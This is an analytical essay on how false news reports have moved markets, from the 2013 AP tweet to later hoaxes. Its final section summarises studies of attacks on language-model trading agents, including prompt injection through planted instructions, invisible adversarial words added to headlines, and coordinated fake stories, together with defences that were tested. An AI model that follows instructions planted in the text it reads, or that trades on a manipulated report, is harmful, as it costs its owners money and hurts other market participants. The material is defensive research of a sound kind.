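The limit on information described earlier, about 6 bits per decision, does little against this kind of attack. If a program can only hold or sell a fixed number of contracts, it has two possible actions, so each decision passes on at most one bit, whatever the size of the sale. At the price just before the fall, that bit could trigger the sale of 30 contracts worth $2.4 million or 30,000 worth $2.4 billion.

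The usual measure can be even more misleading, because it is an average. If a program sells on one decision in a thousand and holds on the rest, the average information in its decisions is at most

$$H=-0.001\log_2 0.001-0.999\log_2 0.999\approx 0.011\text{ bits}$$

Anyone who monitored only this number would see almost nothing getting through, even though the rare sale is just as large as it would be if the program sold every day. A limit in bits blocks only detailed instructions, which the hackers didn't need to send, so the protection has to come from the limit in money.

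### What a program gains by reading

A firm could avoid the problem by not reading the news, but it would lose any benefit the news provides. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general limit on that kind of benefit. They compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first senses the state of the system it controls. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, likens the blind controller to a throttle or a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the system is doing.

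They measure success by the reduction in entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Their result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\le \Delta H_{\text{open}}+I(X;C)$$

The left side is the reduction in entropy by a controller that senses. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve, from any starting distribution. *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the system's initial state *X* and the controller's state *C*, which measures how much information the controller has gained by sensing. Each bit of that information can therefore improve on the blind limit by at most one bit.

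Their simplest example applies easily to trading. Suppose a program holds a position that is equally likely to be on the right side of the next price move (state 0) or the wrong side (state 1). It can keep the position, which leaves the state unchanged, or reverse it, which swaps 0 and 1.

Whether a blind program always keeps its position, always reverses it or tosses a coin, it ends up on the right side half the time, so it removes no uncertainty and the first term on the right is zero. If the program reads one reliable bit that reveals which side it is on, it reverses when it is wrong and keeps its position when it is right, so it always ends in state 0. The entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, the maximum reduction the theorem allows.

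If the source is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. The program is now on the wrong side 10% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. The reduction is therefore again the maximum.

Suppose instead that someone reverses every message from the source, so the program ends up on the wrong side every time. The result is certain, so the entropy still falls by a full bit, and by this measure the control is perfect. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than low entropy. Their theorem limits how much sensing can reduce uncertainty, regardless of who benefits. Someone who can alter the messages can use the same connection that allows the program to be right every time to control its errors.

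Hackers would be more likely to lie once than every time. A source that is wrong once in a thousand messages still provides about 0.99 bits, so its record looks almost perfect. Neither the record nor the theorem measures how much money the program will bet on the one false message. Other researchers have measured success differently. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to general convex cost functions.

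The theorem helps explain why firms keep adding sources. A program can't beat the blind limit by more than it learns, so better results may require more information. But a source that only repeats another, such as a website that copies the AP's stories, adds nothing to the mutual information and still gives hackers another account to break into.

### A reason to respond to hackers

A program can respond to something without having any reason to influence it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this distinction precise with diagrams in which arrows stand for causes. A simple diagram for a news-reading program would be

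$$\begin{array}{ccccccc}
\text{hackers} & \rightarrow & \text{report} & \rightarrow & \text{order} & \rightarrow & \text{profit}\\
 & & \uparrow & & & & \uparrow\\
 & & \text{event} & & \longrightarrow & & \text{later price}
\end{array}$$

A real event affects both the report and the later price, but hackers can also change the report. The program chooses an order based only on the report, and its profit depends on that order and the later price.

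A variable has a response incentive if every optimal way of making the decision would respond to some change in that variable. A diagram allows this exactly when a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision after deleting the arrows into the decision from any observation that provides no useful information about the payoff.

The report is useful because it usually reflects the event, and the event affects the price. Its arrow therefore stays, and so does the path from the hackers through the report to the order. A program can therefore have a response incentive for the hackers' actions even though it has no information about hackers and is trading as well as it can. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. If race affects which school people attend, the best predictions will respond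 to race, even though race is not an input.

A program has a reason to influence a variable only if there is a different path, from its decision through that variable to its payoff. The diagram has no arrow from the order back to the report or the hackers, so the program has no reason to influence either. A program can follow a hoax without being disobedient or having goals of its own.

The events of 2013 suggest one more arrow, from the report directly to the later price, because the false tweet moved prices through the people who believed it. Even a program that recognised the hoax would then have a reason to respond, since it could sell at once and buy back just before the denial. A program might therefore still sell even if better lie detection kept it from being fooled.

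Everitt and colleagues point out that these diagrams show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are. A source that hackers take over every week has the same arrows in the diagram as one they take over once a century.

### Counting the sources

A rough count shows how much the number of sources matters. Suppose each source has a 1% chance per year of carrying a false report convincing enough for the program to act on. The 1% is only illustrative. If the sources fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* sources carries such a report within a year is

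$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

If each source has an independent 1% chance of publishing a convincing false report in a given year, a program that reads 5 sources has a 4.9% chance of receiving at least one that year. With 200 sources the chance is 87%, and the program would receive about two such reports a year on average.

Requiring the program to wait until a second, independent source confirms a report greatly reduces the risk of acting on a false one. Suppose any second report within an hour of the first counts as confirmation. Two hundred sources form 19,900 possible pairs. For any one pair, the chance that both carry a false report in the same year is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that two random times in a year fall within an hour of each other is about 1 in 4,380. Multiplying these three figures gives a yearly chance of about 0.05% that the rule fails, even if the program doesn't check whether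 the two reports describe the same event.

That calculation assumes that no source copies another. The table shows what happens if another source copies some false reports within the hour and the program counts the copies as confirmation. The last two rows leave out the tiny chance of two unrelated false reports.

| Rule | Yearly chance of acting on a false report, 5 sources | With 200 sources |
|---|---|---|
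| Act on any single report | 4.9% | 87% |
| Wait for a second source, no copying | 0.00002% | 0.05% |
| Wait for a second source, 1 in 10 false reports copied | 0.5% | 18% |
| Wait for a second source, 9 in 10 false reports copied | 4.4% | 84% |

Even a low rate of copying greatly weakens the rule. If other sources copy a tenth of false reports, the risk with 200 sources is about 400 times as high as with no copying. The larger group is also likely to contain more sources that copy, so the two columns probably shouldn't use the same copying rate.

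The AP tweet could have passed or failed such a rule, depending on what counted as a source. No other news outlet had the story, so a program that required a second newsroom would not have sold. But BuzzFeed News reported that thousands of people amplified the tweet, so a program that counted accounts would have found plenty of apparent confirmation. Cascio's prediction relied on bots that do this. *(Mis)information diffusion and the financial market* models how false information spreads through a network and examines how the network's shape affects an asset's price.

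### More sources can also expose a lie

Sources correct each other as well as adding danger, but the count includes only the danger. The first clear denials of the AP tweet came from two reporters' own accounts, about two minutes before the AP's formal statement. A program that read only official statements would not have received a denial until the market had almost recovered. One that read only the AP's main account would have received the hoax but neither reporter's denial.

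A simple model shows why breadth helps. Suppose that each person in a position to check a report takes 20 minutes on average to post a denial, and that their delays are independent and follow the exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times. If a program follows *k* of these people, the average wait for the first denial is

$$\frac{20\text{ minutes}}{k}$$

The wait for a denial is 20 minutes with one person, 2 minutes with ten and 12 seconds with a hundred. The advantage of having more people disappears if they all wait for the same press office to speak. The program also has to recognise a denial, and a program that only added up word scores would probably have failed to do so.

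This is a good reply to the claim that reading more always makes a program easier to fool, but it doesn't help with the first sale. A program that scored the tweet in 250 milliseconds could have sold more than two minutes before anyone denied the report. Extra sources could not have provided a warning in time and could only have helped the program decide when to buy back.

Buying back early might even have made the hoax profitable. If the program had sold 30 contracts at 1571 on the false report and bought them back at 1560 when the denials appeared, it would have earned 11 points on each contract, or $16,500 in total. Wider inputs would then protect the firm much better than they would protect the people who bought from it at 1571 or sold near the bottom.

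Denials can also be false. Someone who controls a reporter's account could deny a real attack, and a program that reverses its trades on a single denial would be as easy to manipulate as one that sells on a single report. The corroboration problem applies to denials too, although hackers who want to hide a real event have to silence or outnumber everyone else reporting it.

Exposing false reports has a drawback as well, because the lower trust that weakens the next hoax also makes true reports less useful. *Fake News* found that when an SEC investigation revealed that some articles about companies were fake, traders immediately reacted less to all news on the platforms concerned, including legitimate news. The effect was mostly among small firms with many individual shareholders.

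### News that arrives through prices

Another reply is that a program can't escape false news by not reading it, since a program that follows prices may still sell when other traders believe a hoax and push prices down. Baldauf and Mollner's model of market makers contains a simple version of this. Its slow market makers learn of a change in a security's value only after a delay, but they cancel their own quotes if other market makers post quotes around a new price. They therefore react to the news before it reaches them, by watching better-informed traders.

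In the earlier diagram, a designer could try to protect the program by removing the arrow from the report to the order. Everitt and colleagues recommend a similar change for the university, which can stop its predictions from responding to race by withholding the applicant's high school from its prediction system. This works in their example because no other path leads from race to the prediction. In a market, a second path leads from the hackers to the report, then to other traders' orders, the current price, and finally the program. If the program trades on prices, a designer can't remove this path without taking away its only source of information.

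A program that reads few inputs can still be strongly affected by outside events. In the study that BuzzFeed News reported, Karppi and Crawford describe how others follow "when someone or something begins to sell in earnest". A program several steps away from Twitter may therefore still trade because of a tweet.

Following prices gives a program some protection from false reports, because hackers must first get other traders to trade enough to move the market, and those traders may doubt the report. A program that reads the report directly removes that obstacle and can start the fall itself. If every trader followed only prices, a false report could not set off any selling.

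The difference is probably largest for small companies. The AP tweet reached so many people that it would soon have affected the prices used by any program trading the E-mini. A false story about an obscure firm might cause only one news-reading program to sell, and a price-following program would have no fall to react to until that sale. The reply is right that narrow inputs can't isolate a program from famous hoaxes, but it doesn't show that direct reading adds no risk.

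### Breadth, trust and speed

The argument against wide inputs conflates three properties of a program: how many sources it reads, how much it trusts each one, and how quickly it acts. These had very different effects in 2013, and reading many sources was neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to sell on the hoax. A program that read only the AP's Twitter account would have sold if it trusted that account completely and traded within a quarter of a second. One that read 200 sources, including the reporters who denied the story, could have avoided the mistake if it waited three minutes before trading.

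A program's trust in a source determines whether a single message from it can trigger an order. In the earlier example of word scoring, the false report passed the threshold for selling only when it came from the AP's account. If a firm added 195 accounts that can never trigger a trade alone to 5 that can, the yearly risk in the count above would stay at 4.9%. If all 200 could trigger trades alone, the risk would be 87%. The risk depends on how many sources the program will act on alone, and a firm can keep that number small while the program reads widely.

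If a program trades within a quarter of a second, other sources can't correct a false report before its first order, so each additional trusted source only adds another way for a false report to trigger a trade. Within three minutes, some of those sources become useful checks, but a program that waits that long will miss most of the profit from true news. A firm that competes on speed may therefore prefer to accept the occasional hoax.

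Trust and speed also reinforce each other, because traders are less likely to check a source with a good record, as in the model by Dugast and Foucault. Most of the danger in a case like this therefore comes from acting immediately on one trusted source. Using more sources mainly affects how often that happens. The 87% figure is alarming only for a program that trades on any one of its 200 sources before the others can contradict it.

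## What later and earlier false reports show

The AP tweet combined a trusted source, an open platform and an alarming claim about the whole country, so it alone can't show which of these mattered most. Among other false reports, some reached traders through paid news services, some concerned a single company, and two were accidents.

### Two false reports about companies

In September 2008, a six-year-old newspaper story cut the share price of United Airlines' parent company by three-quarters within minutes. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) traces the fall to a Chicago Tribune article about the company's bankruptcy in 2002. On Sunday 7 September, the article appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper, apparently without a date. A Google News program found it there and made it searchable.

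On Monday morning, an employee of a financial information company who was searching for recent bankruptcies found the article and sent a summary to the Bloomberg Professional service at about 10:53. United's shares, then at $11.85, began to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, three minutes before a headline appeared on Bloomberg's own news service.

According to NPR's Schaper, the information company insisted that Google had dated the story 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman replied that its content was clearly from 2002. A careful reader could have noticed that the story was old, because it mentioned a share price of 97 cents and the shares had opened that day at around $12.

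The only program known to have read the story first was Google's, which doesn't trade. The four minutes between the summary and the fall suggest that the readers were human, as the 15-second gap does for 2013. Lei and Li, in a study cited by Carvalho and colleagues, found that traders relied during the fall on a type of limit order that can take quotes on several exchanges at once. Trades became more frequent but not larger. This is how sellers in a hurry would trade, but it doesn't show whether they were people or programs.

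The shares had already climbed back to about $8 when the NASDAQ exchange halted trading at 11:07. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16. More than half of the fall had reversed before any official correction, presumably because some traders doubted the story or thought $3 was too cheap even if it was true. The halt came too late to prevent the worst prices, but it gave everyone time to read the corrections before trading resumed at 12:30.

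The 2016 false report about Vinci, a large French construction group, was deliberate. At 16:05 on 22 November, Bloomberg and other news agencies received an email containing a forged Vinci press release, which reported that an audit had found false accounts and that the company had dismissed its finance director. *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), by France's financial markets regulator, the AMF, sets out what happened next almost second by second.

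Two journalists on Bloomberg's Paris "speed desk" published the first headline at 16:06:04. The release was 590 words long, which would take most people more than two minutes to read, and the journalists did not dispute that they published before finishing it. Over the next eight minutes, Vinci's shares fell by 18.28%. At 16:08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci told them someone had sent Bloomberg a forged Vinci release in 2014. He also noticed that the new release had the wrong web address. Bloomberg reached a Vinci spokesman at 16:10 and began deleting the headlines and publishing corrections at 16:14:07.

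At 16:27 a second forged release arrived, in which Vinci supposedly denied the first. It stated correctly that the finance director still had his job, but added that the hoaxers had used information leaked from Vinci's offices, which might have made readers wonder whether something was wrong after all. Bloomberg published more headlines in the following minutes. Vinci did not post its genuine denial on its website until 17:02.

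Having people read the text before it reached the market didn't help much here. The journalists had software that marked emails from unknown senders in red, but one of them did not use it and the other used it only for different functions. The marking would have been a poor guide anyway, because only eight of the forty companies in France's main share index had registered addresses, and a genuine Vinci email would also have produced a warning. Users could also dismiss the warning with one click.

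The forgery would also have passed a simple corroboration rule, such as waiting for a second newsroom to report the same news. *Choque de Notícia Falsa* (Brito, 2017), a master's thesis on the case, reports that both Dow Jones and Bloomberg carried the claims within two minutes of the release. But both reports came from the same forgery, so neither was independent confirmation.

### Who paid for the Vinci hoax

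The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019 for spreading information it should have known was false. Bloomberg appealed, arguing that its journalists had acted in good faith and were themselves victims of manipulation. The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected that defence in its *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021) but cut the fine to €3 million, because the AMF had given Bloomberg no credit for correcting itself quickly. France's highest court for such cases, the Cour de cassation, upheld the reduced fine in February 2024. An English version of its ruling is available as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024).

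The company that believed the release paid €3 million. French prosecutors closed their own investigation without identifying the forgers, so nobody was punished for writing it.

According to the appeal ruling, investors who sold because of the false news lost €6.5 million, a rare official figure for real losses. Iriri and Veryzhenko (2025), in *Regulating Financial Market Technologies*, put the temporary fall in paper value at billions of euros, so the real losses were less than 1% of it. This supports the earlier suspicion that the $136.5 billion "lost" in 2013 greatly exaggerates investors' real losses that day, although the ratio may differ for a whole market.

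The Vinci case also tested automatic trading halts, which defenders of containment rely on. According to the AMF, Euronext, the Paris exchange, halted the shares twice on the way down and once on the way up. Each halt applied when the price moved outside a band, set at 10% for the largest French companies. But Iriri and Veryzhenko found that trading moved to two rival markets, Bats and Chi-X, during the halts, so a halt on one exchange offers weak protection if sellers can use another that is still open.

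### Headlines that few people believed

Larry Tabb said in 2013 that the AP report would have caused a much larger fall if it had appeared on the Dow Jones feed. On 10 October 2017, between 9:34 and 9:36 in the morning, that feed did carry false headlines, which announced that Google was buying Apple. Dow Jones said it had published them by mistake during a technology test, according to iMediaEthics' *Dow Jones posts fake news about Google buying Apple*.

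A false Dow Jones newswire story about Google buying Apple gave a ridiculous price of $9 billion for a company worth more than $800 billion. PYMNTS reports that the story also claimed Steve Jobs, who had died before the story ran, had agreed to the deal in 2010, and that Google's employees had responded "Yay." Apple's shares rose briefly to $158 and settled back to about $156, a difference of 1.3%. City A.M.'s *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* judged that the effect on the market was minimal.

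Even so, Apple's share price rose, although anyone who believed that the company was about to change hands for a hundredth of its value should have sold. A program that recognised a takeover and identified Apple as the target, but ignored the price, would have bought the shares, because takeovers normally raise the target's share price. Gizmodo thought that trading programs were the likely cause, and PYMNTS also suspected them. This is plausible but still a guess, because the US market had been open for only four minutes, when prices often jump about, and nobody has published records of who bought.

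If news-reading programs did buy, other traders quickly corrected them. A false story on a paid feed can evidently be too silly to do much damage. The case doesn't refute Tabb, because he was talking about a report that people would have found believable.

### A fake picture and a stolen account

On 22 May 2023, a picture that appeared to show a large plume of smoke near the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter. It was probably AI-generated. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) describes it as possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. Just after 10:00, the S&P 500 was down about 0.3%, its lowest point of the session so far, but it rebounded quickly as people learned that the picture was fake.

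The accounts that spread the fake image of a Pentagon explosion included ZeroHedge, a financial news site, and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no connection with Bloomberg. Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* reports that the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim to more than three million followers. The AP's account had fewer than two million in 2013, yet its false report moved the S&P 500 about three times as far, so reach alone doesn't explain the size of the fall. Traders had much less reason to trust RT than the AP about an explosion in Washington.

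Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed out that in the fake 2023 picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, a fence melted into the crowd barriers. He also noted that no other witnesses had posted anything. The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher's *Fake photo used in claim*. An analyst quoted in The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) blamed trading machines for the market dip. A program that read only text could not have checked the picture, but it could have scored the words RT posted with it, "Reports of an explosion near the Pentagon in Washington DC".

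The hack of the SEC's account on 9 January 2024 was more like the AP case. The false post announced that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors had long expected. The SEC makes that decision itself, so no source could have been more authoritative. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, soon denied the approval from his personal account. According to Fortune's *The SEC's X account got hacked by a 25-year-old* (2024), the false post stayed up for 25 minutes, and bitcoin rose by $1,000 and then fell by $2,000. DL News gives a rise of about 2% and a fall of 6%. The two sources differ on the size of the fall, since $2,000 was only about 4% at the time, but both show that bitcoin fell further than it had risen.

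Eric Council Jr., a 25-year-old from Alabama, posed as an SEC employee to take over the employee's phone number, and his partners used it to get into the SEC's account without needing the password. He was later sentenced to 14 months in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia said the purpose of the conspiracy was to manipulate the value of bitcoin. The charges over the AP hack, by contrast, include no claim that the hackers were trying to move prices.

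| False report | Channel | Largest move | First correction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United bankruptcy, 2008 | Newspaper website, then Bloomberg's service | United shares −76% | 23 minutes after the summary | Reached the predicted price in the seventh session |
| White House bombs, 2013 | AP's Twitter account | S&P 500 −0.93% | Just over 2 minutes | Within about 5 minutes |
| Vinci accounts, 2016 | Forged email, then news agencies | Vinci shares −18.28% | 8 minutes after the first headline | 2 to 3 days to return to the predicted range |
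| Google buys Apple, 2017 | Dow Jones Newswires | Apple shares about +1.3% | Unclear; headlines ran for 2 minutes | Brief rise, then back to about $156 |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Facebook, then Twitter | S&P 500 about −0.3% | Roughly 20 minutes | Quick |
| Bitcoin funds, 2024 | SEC's X account | Bitcoin about +2% | Soon after the post | Fell below its starting price |

### Paid feeds and open platforms

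These cases don't show that paid feeds produce faster moves. Prices began to fall 15 to 22 seconds after the AP's free tweet, but took about four minutes to start falling after the United summary reached Bloomberg's paying customers. Vinci's shares took eight minutes to complete their fall, although most of it could have happened early on. The published figures don't give the time when the selling started.

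Prices moved more after false reports on paid channels, but comparing the raw percentages is misleading. Bankruptcy can make one company's shares almost worthless, while even a serious attack would lower the whole market by only a few percent. A fairer comparison uses the implied belief calculated earlier, which is the actual fall divided by the fall that a true report would have caused.

For United, the old article happens to supply an estimate of the second number. Suppose that a new bankruptcy would have pushed the shares back to the 97 cents they cost in 2002. The implied belief at the lowest price is then

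$$q=\frac{11.85-3.00}{11.85-0.97}\approx 81\%$$

The shares were at about $8 when NASDAQ halted trading, and the same formula gives 35% at that price. The lower figure is probably closer to what most traders thought, since the $3 price lasted only briefly and may have been due in large part to missing quotes and stop-loss orders.

The estimate for Vinci is rougher. The forged release claimed that the company had overstated its 2015 operating profit by €2.49 billion and had earned only €1.225 billion, which would mean that about two-thirds of the reported profit did not exist. If a true report would also have lowered the share price by two-thirds, the 18.28% fall implies that traders gave the release a 27% chance of being true. The trading halts may have kept that figure from going higher.

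Assuming that a real attack would have lowered shares by 5%, the AP tweet produced about 20% of that fall and the Pentagon picture produced 6%. The two reports that traders received through professional news services therefore seem to have been more convincing than the two that spread on Twitter, so Tabb's prediction looks reasonable in this respect. But there are only four numbers, each based on a guess, and the AP figure is much closer to Vinci's than to the Pentagon picture's. The reputation of the source seems to matter more than whether its readers pay for it.

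A program that weights its sources by trust would have ignored most of the accounts that spread the Pentagon picture. But it would have been highly vulnerable to the Vinci headlines, because they came from a service that firms pay for so that they can act on news without checking it.

### Why company shares recover slowly

The S&P 500 recovered within minutes in 2013 and quickly in 2023, but shares in United and Vinci took days to recover. United closed 11.2% below the previous day's price, even though anyone could have known by then that the story was six years old.

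Some of that difference might reflect other news. To allow for this, Carvalho and colleagues estimated how United's shares normally moved with the wider market, other airlines and oil:

$$r_{U,t}-r_t=c+\beta_M(r_{M,t}-r_t)+\beta_A(r_{A,t}-r_t)+\beta_O(r_{O,t}-r_t)+e_t$$

Each *r* with a capital letter is a return over 15 minutes, for United (*U*), the S&P 500 (*M*), a world airline index (*A*) and crude oil (*O*). The plain *r* is the return on a safe investment, and *e* is the part of United's return that the other three don't explain. The researchers fitted the model to data from March 2008 to the last trading day before the false report. They then used the later returns on the market, airlines and oil to calculate how United's price would have moved if the old story had never resurfaced.

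The actual price stayed below this prediction for the rest of that week, by 19% on average. The model's margin of error grows with time, but after three sessions, when two standard errors amounted to about 20% of the predicted price, United was still below that range. It reached the predicted price on 16 September, the seventh session counting the day of the accident, and for about a week afterwards the two differed by an average of only 0.3%. That close match is the best reason to trust the model's predictions for the earlier days.

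Carvalho and colleagues tested three explanations. The scare might have driven traders away from United's shares, making them harder to sell and therefore less valuable. But in the following days spreads were about normal and trading was, if anything, unusually heavy. Investors might have become suspicious of all news about the company and assumed the worst, which should have made the shares more volatile and more prone to sudden falls. The returns on the following days showed neither. Finally, trouble at the banks might have weighed on the shares, because this was the week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and United had recently raised cash from a bank with close ties to Lehman. Adding a measure of the health of US banks to the model made almost no difference.

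Shares in four of the largest other airlines also fell, by 26% to 32% at their worst, and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down, although the false story was not about them. A program that followed prices could have sold these shares even if it had not processed the article and did not trade the company the article was about.

Brito applied a similar method to Vinci, using three models. The shares fell from €61.56 to €49.93, closed at €58.80, and took two to three days to return to the predicted range. The evidence is weaker than for United, because she used a range of only one standard error, and even an undisturbed share would be below that about a sixth of the time. She found no lasting effect on Bouygues, another French construction company, while Iriri and Veryzhenko did find abnormal falls in related shares. Both findings may be right, because Bouygues was the only other company Brito tested.

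The slower recoveries may be partly because the companies themselves issued the denials. In 2013, reporters with no stake in share prices could confirm that the White House was intact. A company accused of hiding losses would deny it whether or not the accusation was true, so its denial is less convincing. This explanation fits Vinci better than United, because anyone could look up the original article in United's case.

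The bitcoin case shows a different kind of failed recovery. If the false approval and the denial had cancelled out, the price should have returned to where it started. Some holders may have taken the denial as a sign that the SEC would refuse approval, but the real approval came the next day. A denial of something that may still happen is harder to interpret than a denial of an explosion, because traders still have to guess what the SEC will decide.

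### Whether the moves have grown

Market falls after false reports appear to have shrunk from 0.93% in 2013 to about 0.3% in 2023, but the larger reaction to a false report in 2025 suggests that traders and their programs had not learned to be careful. On 7 April 2025, during heavy selling over Donald Trump's new tariffs, a false report that he was considering a 90-day pause spread on X, and the television channel CNBC and Reuters repeated it. US shares rose by several percent within minutes and fell back after the White House denied the report. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries.

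The size of these moves seems to depend mainly on how much the claim would have mattered if true. A tariff pause would have changed the expected profits of thousands of companies, and investors were eager for news of one. Quotes in the E-mini market were also unusually thin that spring. In May 2023 the market was calm and the claim concerned one building. Three cases in twelve years, under such different conditions, can't show whether trading programs have made the market more or less likely to move on false reports.

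The 2023 dip may not even belong on the list. Snopes cites a fall of 0.26% four minutes after one prominent account posted the picture, but is careful to say only that the picture may have caused it. Suppose that the market typically moves by 1% in a day (one standard deviation) and that its movements are random. Over *m* minutes of a 390-minute trading day, the typical movement is then

$$1\%\times\sqrt{\frac{m}{390}}$$

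The typical movement over four minutes is about 0.1%, so a fall of 0.26% is about 2.6 times the typical movement. A trading day contains nearly a hundred four-minute periods, so a fall that large would occur by chance roughly once every two days. The 2013 fall was more than 12 times the typical movement for a period of its length, which rules out coincidence. The Pentagon picture probably had some effect, given the timing and the rebound, but the true effect could easily have been half the reported one.

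### False reports that nobody records

All of these cases are famous because prices moved, or because the source was so well known that its mistake was itself news. Timelines and court rulings rarely cover false reports that moved nothing. For example, most of the recurring rumours of presidential assassinations that Michael Gorham mentions do not appear in the literature. Including them would make the average effect of a false report look much smaller.

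The same problem affects the finding about recovery. Researchers have little to explain when a share price recovers at once, so they are more likely to write about one that stays down. The United and Vinci cases show that incomplete recovery is possible, but not how common it is.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who profit from a false report have every reason to keep it out of the newspapers. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2017), in *Fake News in Financial Markets*, studied a large set of fake articles about companies and found temporary price effects mainly in small firms. They found that markets were efficient for large firms, meaning here that the articles did not mislead investors. At smaller firms, the fake articles often coincided with press releases and insider trading, a hint that some of the firms were manipulating their own share prices.

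Nearly all the famous cases involve large companies or whole markets, which many people watch, so someone usually exposes the lie within half an hour. For a program that trades shares in small companies, the more relevant danger may be a false article that moves one company's share price by a few percent and that nobody bothers to deny.

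## How language models that trade on news respond to false reports

A program that added up word values could not flag the AP tweet as suspicious, because its formula did not account for how the AP normally writes. A language model might do better, because its training text includes many AP stories and it could detect that the tweet broke the agency's usual style.

Unlike a program that matches news against a word list, a language model may follow an instruction that someone has planted in the news, because it receives its owner's instructions and the day's news as one stretch of text. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is a newer form of the confused deputy problem. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* describes a manipulated email that made an agent in Microsoft's Copilot reveal private information. A program that can only place orders could not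 leak an inbox this way, but a planted instruction could still make it place a bad order.

### False reports and planted instructions

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared the two dangers. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, to trade 15 American stocks. For each decision, it received real prices, technical indicators, its current position and some news, then answered buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares. The researchers recorded its decision on ordinary news, then added one false item and counted how often the decision changed. When they repeated the test without a false item, none of 150 decisions changed, so random variation can't explain the results.

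Planted instructions changed 14% of the agent's decisions, while false information changed 62%. The agent mostly ignored instructions in the text it read but acted on anything that looked like news, because that was its job. Two short false reports about a company's executives changed the agent's decision every time, on all 15 stocks.

The presentation of a claim mattered more than its content. In a small follow-up test, removing either the named source or the urgent tone from one of these reports cut its success rate from 100% to zero. The hackers' 2013 tweet had both, as it began with "Breaking" and came from the AP's account. Wang and Saxena assumed that an attacker could not take over a news agency's account, so a hoax like the one in 2013 could be more convincing than any they tested.

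Their results are less informative about reports that concern the whole market, because nearly all the false items were about single companies. The item closest to the White House report was a surprising inflation figure, which changed 49% of decisions.

A single false report also did little financial damage, because ordinary price movements were much larger than the effect of one bad trade. The agent typically put about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power into the trade, but after two months the account was worth slightly more on average than it would have been without the hoax.

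### What false news does to returns

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested a longer campaign of false news. They replayed October prices for about 100 Nasdaq stocks and gave each agent $5,000. One agent, which chose its own tools and steps, earned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with true news. With coordinated false stories, it earned 5.26%, less than it earned without news. But one month is too short to separate skill from luck, especially since true news more than doubled the volatility of the agent's returns.

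A different agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% on false news with much smaller swings. Yan and colleagues attribute this to its structure rather than to any ability to spot the lies. It had invested only 27% of its money on average, compared with 69% for the first agent under the same attack, so less of its money was at risk.

Someone can also alter a true headline without people noticing. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a program that combined a price forecast with a language model's tone scores and traded ten large American stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. Each experiment altered the headlines about one company on one day, and they ran one for every company and day with news. One alteration stopped the software from recognising the company's name, and the other added negative words that human readers could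 not see.

When the program used FinBERT to read the news, it earned 19.2% on unaltered headlines. The two alterations lowered that return by an average of 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, and by 17.7 points in the worst case. These are large losses for one day's headlines, but a changed trade also changes how much money the program has for every later trade, so some of the extreme results are luck. One alteration raised the return by 4.6 points.

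Trading agents may not gain much even from true news. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents received either another company's headlines, with the names changed to match, or no headlines. Neither change made their decisions worse, although they had cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in ordinary runs. Rizvani and colleagues found that news did help, since their program earned only 7.9% from prices alone. If news doesn't improve an agent's returns, its owner risks harm from false reports for no benefit.

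### Which defences helped

In Rizvani and colleagues' tests, a filter that restored the altered company names stopped that attack completely, but they expect attackers to find alterations that the filter misses. The filter would also have let the AP tweet through, because nothing in the tweet was hidden.

Checking the news against prices is a broader defence. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to true stories and gave them to an agent trading Bitcoin. About 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, and they changed 27% of its decisions. The agent resisted the false stories better when it also received a structured summary of past prices, which let it check whether a story fitted the market. This check works for a false claim about a trend, but it would not have helped at 13:08 on 23 April 2013, because the morning's prices could not show whether a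 bomb had just gone off.

Wang and Saxena also divided the work among several agents. In their test, false items changed 75% of decisions by a single agent, but only 9% when three analysts reported separately to another agent, which compared their views before a trader acted. When the three analysts debated each other instead, false items changed 74% of decisions. All three had read the same false item, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), Sua, Dong and colleagues similarly found that the way agents pass information to each other can dampen the effect of false social media posts.

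The false report still succeeded every time when it appeared among 240 other headlines, but those headlines were general market commentary and none of them contradicted it.

### Many agents and one report

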